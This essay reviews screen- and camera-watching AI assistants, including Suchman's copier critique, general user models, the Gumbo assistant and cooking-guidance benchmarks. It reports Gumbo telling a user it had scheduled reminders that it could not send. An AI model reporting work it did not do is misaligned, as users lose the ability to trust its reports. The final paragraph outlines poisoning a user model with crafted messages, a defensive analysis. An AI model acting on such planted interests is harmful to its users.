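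An assistant can ask a general question such as "Is there anything else I should know?" without having a particular possibility in mind. But the user then has to work out what is relevant, and someone thinking of only one Friday meeting has no reason to mention a second calendar.

The assistant can also state its guess, for instance by replying that it is about to cancel the three o'clock budget meeting. A user who meant a different meeting would see the mistake immediately, even though the assistant did not suspect one. The user still has to make the repair, but they have something specific to correct if they read the message before the cancellation goes out.

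## Assistants that watch the screen or the room

An assistant that can't read a user's second calendar may cancel the wrong meeting and have no reason to doubt its choice. The obvious remedy is to give it access to more of the user's situation. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini accept photographs and files as well as text, and phone users can also share their screen or a live camera view. Some research systems watch continuously, so the user doesn't have to decide what to show.

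### A copier with more sensors

Xerox had the same idea for copiers. *Interactive user support system and method using sensors and machine knowledge* (Smith, Kurtz and colleagues, 1996), a patent first filed in 1993, describes a built-in help system with many more ways of tracking its user. Its sensors could detect paper in the feeder, open internal covers, the user's position, and abnormal machine sounds. Users could also talk to it through a voice recognition device.

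The program was designed to handle mistakes more tactfully than the old help system. If someone clearing a paper jam skipped the second step and started on the third, it would help with the third and interrupt about the second only if the user tried to restart the machine without doing it. It would also redirect users who did something the task didn't require, which might have helped the pairs who closed the wrong cover.

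The patent's system would probably not have helped the user who loaded one page of three, because it offers no unrequested help while everything appears to be going well, as her job did. The patent also describes the ordinary controls as sensing "operator actions/intentions", but pressing a button doesn't necessarily reveal what the operator wants. The patent reports no tests with users.

### Inferring aims from everything on a screen

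Omar Shaikh, who led the study of repairs in chat logs, has also worked on a system with a much wider view of the user. In *Creating General User Models from Computer Use*, Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues (2025) complain that applications have "pinhole views of users". In her 1986 talk, Suchman used the same word, "pin-hole", for the copier's view.

A *general user model* is a collection of plain-English statements about a person, each with a confidence score. The program builds it by watching, in five steps:

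1. **Observe.** When the user types or moves the mouse, the program takes a screenshot. A model that can interpret images writes out what changed on the screen and describes what the user did.
2. **Audit.** A language model judges whether the user would object to the program keeping this information, and blocks it if so.
3. **Propose.** The language model explains what the observation suggests and writes a statement about the user. It scores its confidence from 1 to 10, which the program converts to a scale from 0 to 1, and estimates how soon the statement will go out of date.
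4. **Retrieve.** The program searches its earlier statements for related ones, favouring recent ones.
5. **Revise.** The language model compares the old and new statements, rewrites them and scores its confidence again.

For example, a wedding invitation on the screen supports the statement that the user is invited to a wedding, with a confidence of 1.0. The program might infer that the user needs to buy or rent a suit, but with a confidence of only 0.4, because nobody has said so. Unlike the copier's program, a general user model can record this kind of uncertainty, and it can include any goal the language model can describe.

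To favour recent statements, the program multiplies each one's relevance by e^(−2 × decay × age in days). A statement with a decay score of 0.6 therefore keeps about 30% of its relevance after one day. (The paper is inconsistent about the direction of this score. It gives "is a Ph.D. student" a score of 1.0 as an example of slow decay, but under the formula that would make it fade faster.)

Revision can make the program more confident than the evidence justifies. In one example from the paper, the program had generated the statement that the user periodically viewed ice cream recipes while writing, with a confidence of 6 out of 10. It then generated another, also at 6, that the user had messaged recipes to a colleague during a meeting. Its revised statement was that the user "is regularly distracted by ice cream recipes", at 10 out of 10. That score does not allow for the possibility that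 the colleague had asked for a recipe.

### Checking the statements with the people they describe

Shaikh and colleagues first tested the method on email. Eighteen people each ran the program on their last 200 emails and then judged 30 of the resulting statements about themselves, ten from the full system and ten from each of two simpler versions. The researchers sampled statements at different levels of confidence, so the results don't depend only on the most confident ones.

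| Version | Statements judged accurate | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 76% | 0.17 |
| Without the search for related statements | 73% | 0.36 |
| Without the search or revision | 74% | No confidence scores |

The differences in accuracy could be due to chance, but participants preferred the full system's statements in direct comparisons. The Brier score measures how well the confidence scores matched the outcomes, and lower is better. A statement with 0.8 confidence contributes (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 to the average if it is true, and 0.8² = 0.64 if it is false.

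Shaikh and colleagues conclude that the system is well calibrated, meaning that its confidence tends to match how often it is right. Every statement with the top confidence score was accurate. But if the system had given every statement a confidence of 76%, its Brier score would have been 0.76 × 0.24, or about 0.18, almost as good as its actual score of 0.17.

In a second test, five people let the system watch their screens for five days. They judged 79% of the sampled statements accurate, but the system's confidence ratings had a Brier score of 0.28, worse than the 0.25 it would have received for rating every statement at 50%. Most of the error came from low confidence in true statements. Underconfidence is safer than overconfidence, but an assistant that relied on these ratings would have ignored much of what the system got right.

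The people in these tests were judging statements about themselves, so they were better placed than any outside rater to say what they had been trying to do. However, some of the statements were easy to get right. One participant asked, "What's so special about this?" Their model included the fact that they worked for a certain company.

### Acting on the picture

The five participants also used Gumbo, an assistant that turned the statements into suggestions and started work on some of them. One participant was moving across the country with a roommate. Without being asked, Gumbo worked backwards from the moving date to plan a schedule within their budget and found moving services, even though half of the conversation with the roommate wasn't in English. Participants rated a quarter of the suggestions 6 or 7 out of 7.

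Gumbo decides whether to show a suggestion in much the same way as an assistant might decide whether to ask a question. It estimates the chance that the suggestion is useful (P), the benefit if it is (B), the cost of a useless interruption (F) and the cost of withholding a useful suggestion (M). It interrupts if:

P × B − (1 − P) × F > −P × M

Rearranging this gives P > F ÷ (B + F + M). With invented values of B = 10 for the benefit, F = 3 for a useless interruption and M = 2 for a missed suggestion, Gumbo should interrupt when the chance that the interruption will be useful is above 3 ÷ 15, or 20%.

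The same language model estimates all four numbers from the same statements about the user, so one misreading can distort every part of the calculation. The rule also evaluates each suggestion separately, even though a tenth interruption in an hour is more annoying than the first. Too many suggestions passed, so the researchers had to limit Gumbo to one a minute.

About a fifth of the suggestions were on the right track but failed when Gumbo tried to carry them out. One participant received a message that Gumbo had scheduled reminders so that he could watch a college game during working hours, but Gumbo had no access to anything that could send a reminder. Like the copier user whose display confirmed that her copies were done, he saw a message that looked right and no sign of the failure. Gumbo's detailed information about him didn't help, because the missing information was about Gumbo.

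### Following a cook through a camera

Cooking from a recipe resembles the copier tasks more closely, because the person carries out written steps by hand. *Can Multi-Modal LLMs Provide Live Step-by-Step Task Guidance?* (Bhattacharyya, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark called Qualcomm Interactive Cooking. It uses existing recordings of people preparing dishes, filmed from the cook's viewpoint. Many of the cooks make mistakes, such as measuring out a tablespoon instead of a teaspoon, and the researchers marked when each one happened.

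A model receives the recipe and the video as it unfolds. It has to give each instruction, recognise when the cook has completed it, and point out mistakes as they happen. A response counts if it comes within 15 seconds of the right moment.

| Model | Completed steps recognised | Mistakes caught | Alarms that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 23.1% | 22% | 1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 18.9% | 1% | 18% |
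| LiveMamba | 31.5% | 10% | 17% |
| LiveMamba, each step tested separately | 51.0% | 17% | 22% |

The researchers trained LiveMamba, a small model, for this task. The other two are general models, which they prompted every five seconds to check for completed steps and mistakes. Another model, VideoLLM-online, caught 98% of the mistakes, but only 2% of its alarms were for real mistakes.

Errors tend to spread from one step to the next. If the model misses the end of a step, it stays on that step after the cook has finished it, and compares everything that follows with the wrong instruction. The copier pair who had already made their master copy got stuck in a similar way. LiveMamba did much better when the researchers tested each step separately, because earlier errors could no longer affect later steps.

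Several general models made the opposite error and declared steps complete too early. The researchers suggest that this comes from training on questions about whole videos, where the ending is always available.

LiveMamba takes 1.1 seconds on average to begin a response, and its separate planning model takes another 6.1 seconds to choose the next step when a cook departs from the recipe. In the puzzle experiments, a three-second delay removed most of the benefit of a shared view, though most recipes allow more time than a puzzle does.

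The people in the recordings can't hear the assistant, a setup Bhattacharyya and colleagues compare to a "non-reactive simulation". The assistant's warnings can't help or confuse the cook, and the cook can't reply that the extra sugar is deliberate. The benchmark therefore measures whether a model can recognise what is happening and speak at the right time, but not whether the cook and the assistant could sort out a misunderstanding.

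### Newer models still struggle to correct people

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *GuideMe*, tested newer models on a wider range of recordings, including fitness exercises and handling objects as well as cooking. Their tests included moments when an assistant should speak and moments when it should stay silent. Gemini 3 Pro wrongly stayed silent at 22% of all the moments and wrongly spoke at 19%. (The paper's conclusion describes the 22% as a share of the moments that needed a response. By the paper's own table, that share was closer to a third.)

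Gemini also did worse at correcting people, scoring 20 out of 100 for pointing out errors and 33 for ordinary instructions. In one recording of a person making a mug pizza, the reference answer was a warning to use a clean, dry measuring spoon. Doubao-Seed-1.8, a model from ByteDance, instead wrote "Great, herbs are added" and went on to the cheese. The copier gave the same kind of misleading confirmation, although the reference answer here is open to question because a warning about the spoon is more of a precaution than a response to a visible mistake.

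These results may overstate how well the models perform, because before each test Liu and colleagues gave the model a record of what an ideal assistant would have told the user so far. When Doubao had to rely on its own earlier messages, it wrongly stayed silent at 51% of the moments, compared with 6% when it had the ideal record.

### A timer that never looks at the video

A model can also score well on such tests without recognising much. In *Speak When You See It*, Chen (2026) compared models with rules that ignore the video. One rule raises an alarm 25 seconds into every step and marks the step complete at 30 seconds. Chen tested it on the harder part of the Qualcomm benchmark, in which cooks depart from the planned order of steps. The F1 score in the table ranges from 0 to 1 and combines the share of mistakes caught with the share of alarms that were right.

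| Method | Correctly performed steps confirmed on time | F1 for mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm at 25 seconds, complete at 30 | 0% | 0.316 |
| The blind rule that confirmed the most steps | 46.6% | 0 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 18.1% | 0.203 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 23.9% | 0.189 |
| Chen's trained model | 40.8% | 0.247 |

(Chen gave the models the starting time of each step, so these scores aren't comparable with the earlier ones.)

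Each blind rule in the table is useless on one of the two measures, but rules can be mixed. For each of the twelve general models Chen tested on this benchmark, some blind rule or mixture of rules did at least as well on both measures. Chen gave the rules an advantage by tuning them on the test videos, but they still had less access to the user's situation than the copier, which could at least detect a closed cover.

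A blind rule can score points by guessing when steps usually end, because the benchmark counts responses within 15 seconds of the right moment and 91% of the remarks about mistakes belong exactly at the end of a step. On a second benchmark, where a human coach had given the feedback live, Qwen3.8-Max did slightly better than the blind rules.

Chen then trained a small model to rely on the picture. The training examples included pairs of moments from the same recording, each the same number of seconds into a step. The cook had finished the step in one but not in the other, so elapsed time couldn't distinguish them. On new pairs, the trained model correctly identified the finished step 90–92% of the time. Judging by how long each step usually takes would have been right only 65% of the time. When Chen substituted a different recording, usually of the same recipe, the share of steps confirmed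 on time fell from 41% to 13%.

So the model does use what the camera shows, but its warnings were often about the wrong problem. Chen checked 25 warnings that had counted as correct because of their timing, and 13 were about a different mistake from the one that had occurred. A cook who is warned about the salt when the pan is too hot may be no better off, and may waste time looking for a mistake that isn't there.

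Other tests of mistake detection have had the same weakness. Wen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *PROVIA*, point out that a common method cuts each recording at its first mistake, so a rule that always raises an alarm at a fixed time is right in every case. They use complete recordings instead, because every step after a mistake has to be judged against what the person has done rather than against the plan, a point that also applies to Suchman's copier.

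### Would better sensing have been enough?

In 1993, Alonso Vera and Herbert Simon made the best-known argument that a machine with better sensors and a better program could avoid the copier's trouble. Simon was the longtime collaborator of Allen Newell, one of the two men in the copier film. Vera and Simon argued that a symbol-processing system, which uses symbols to represent the world, can perceive its circumstances and respond to them. It doesn't have to carry out a fixed plan, because it can act, check the result and revise. By this reasoning, the copier's trouble came from its poor sensors and simple program.

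The general user model supports this argument well. Its statements about the user are symbols that anyone can read, and it revises them as new evidence arrives, without a stored plan to match. Chen's model also responds to circumstances, because it can tell a finished step from an unfinished one when the time is the same. Both systems interpret images with neural networks, which Vera and Simon were not mainly defending, but both can take account of what is happening in front of them, at least some of the time.

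They also show that sensing alone is not enough. The general models in the cooking tests received the same video as the trained ones but couldn't interpret it well enough, and they did worse than a timer. Vera and Simon could accept this, since engineers can build better interpretation too.

In her 2021 afterword, which also summarises her 2007 book *Human-Machine Reconfigurations*, Suchman acknowledges that computing has advanced through more data, more storage and faster processing, but she still holds that people work out together what they mean. In 1986 she had described the asymmetry between people and machines as one in the "available means" for producing and interpreting a situation, so a camera would reduce only part of it. She noted that doctors and patients are also unequal, but they can still use ordinary conversation to understand each other.

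Her argument is strongest when the user has not yet settled on an aim. Someone looking at flats in another city may not have decided whether to move. A screenshot can't reveal a decision they haven't made, though a good question might help them make it. A general user model could give "wants to move" a confidence of 0.5, but that treats the decision as a hidden fact about the user, when they still have to make it.

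When a user rejects one of Gumbo's suggestions, the program converts the rejection into text and treats it like any other observation, although users normally know best what they wanted. Gumbo also makes inferences without checking them, and one participant suggested that it ask the user when its confidence is low. But these are design choices, and the programmers could add a question and give corrections more weight, just as the copier's designers could have added a test for missing pages.

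The cooking benchmark can't test whether a machine could take part in settling what a person's actions are for, because its cooks can't answer the machine. A perfect score would still show that a machine can follow a person's actions, which would be a serious result against anyone who thought that impossible.

Suchman's position also has a weakness. Ivan Leudar, reviewing the 1987 edition of her book in *Book reviews*, accepted her criticism of planning research but asked what explains situated action itself, including how people act rationally without deliberating. He thought the reply "we just do it" wasn't enough. Without such an explanation, it is hard to specify what a machine would have to do to count as working out a meaning with somebody. If nothing a machine did could count, then its performance couldn't be evidence for or against her view.

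In *Asymmetric Communication*, Fenoglio (2026) argues that only the people in an exchange with a language model can judge what is correct, and only they are accountable. More capable models don't change this, because the argument is about a participant's standing among people who can hold one another responsible. Fenoglio accepts that no behavioural evidence could establish such standing.

Gumbo never set the reminders. If the participant had missed his game, he would have suffered the consequences and could not have held Gumbo responsible. This example concerns accountability, and it gives no reason to expect that an assistant with a camera would overlook a cook's mistake, or that a copier with a camera would have missed a closed handler.

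Vera and Simon therefore have the better argument about whether machines can respond to circumstances, and the recent systems strengthen it. Suchman's claim that people create meaning together is plausible when their aims are unsettled, but neither system is a fair test of it. Many of the copier's failures didn't involve unsettled aims. The user with three pages knew what she wanted, and a competent model with a camera might well have noticed the other two pages in her hand.

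Suchman recommends that designers work with the differences between people and machines instead of hiding them. Gumbo already does this in one way that no human helper could, by listing what it has inferred about the user on a page where the user can edit or delete any statement. *AROMA* (2025) describes cooking help for blind and low-vision people that combines a wearable camera with non-visual information the cook provides aloud. The cook can mention a burnt smell that the camera can't detect, while the camera provides some of the visual information the cook lacks.

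### What the user gives up

Watching a user more closely gives the machine more access to the user without helping the user understand the machine. Two of the five people who tried Gumbo sometimes forgot that it was recording their screens. Participants could usually work out which website or message a factual statement came from, but they found it harder to tell why the program had concluded, for instance, that someone was unhappy with their job. The asymmetry could therefore end up reversed, with users having little idea what the machine has concluded from watching nearly everything they do.

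The program audits information before storing it, following Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity. The theory holds that sharing information is acceptable when it fits the norms of the setting the information came from. For example, a patient expects a doctor to pass test results to a specialist but not to an employer. The program identifies what kind of information is on the screen, whom it is about and who would receive it, then uses the user's past behaviour to decide whether to store the information.

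In the email test, participants flagged 7 of 180 statements as violating their privacy. In the screen test, the program stored inferences about sensitive topics because one participant had discussed them with other people. But telling a friend something is different from agreeing to let a computer record it. The participant thought the program should apply a stricter standard than the user's own behaviour implied, and that users should be able to inspect the audit itself.

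The audit also comes after a model has converted the screenshot into text, so it limits what the program keeps but not what the model processes. It therefore matters who runs the models. Shaikh and colleagues recommend running everything on the user's own device or private servers. In their study, the models ran on servers that only the research team could access, and one participant would never have installed Gumbo without knowing and trusting the researchers.

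### Other people in the picture

An assistant that watches a screen or a room also collects information about people who never agreed to take part. One person in the email test was surprised to find friends' names in the statements, and the moving plan drew on messages from a roommate. The user decides whether to delete a statement, and the friend or roommate may not know that it exists.

*When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 58 studies of what happens when an assistant designed for one person involves others. The risks include showing one person's stored information to another user and drawing sensitive conclusions about people who don't use the assistant. An assistant can also mistake another person's speech for its user's, so it may change a recipe when a visitor in the kitchen says, "Skip the salt." Standard chat formats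 make this mistake more likely because they put all human input under a single "user" label.

Models have similar trouble with actions. *EgoGapBench* (2026) tests whether they can choose the right action for the person wearing the camera when other people are in view. The models scored far below humans, even when told explicitly to rule out the other people's actions. After training on first-person video, five models understood scenes about as well as before, but their average score on choosing the wearer's action fell by 34 percentage points.

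General user models can make the same kind of mistake with text. One participant had received a phishing email, and the program inferred with fairly high confidence that the participant was interested in its subject. The email was on the screen, so reading the screen more accurately would not have prevented the error. The program had treated an unsolicited email as evidence of what the participant wanted.

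Someone could also exploit this by sending messages designed to plant a false interest in the user model. Every application that relied on the model would then act on that interest. Shaikh and colleagues suggest having the program ask users to confirm anything that seems out of character. That might catch a sudden interest in gold coins, but a careful attacker would choose an interest the person could plausibly have.
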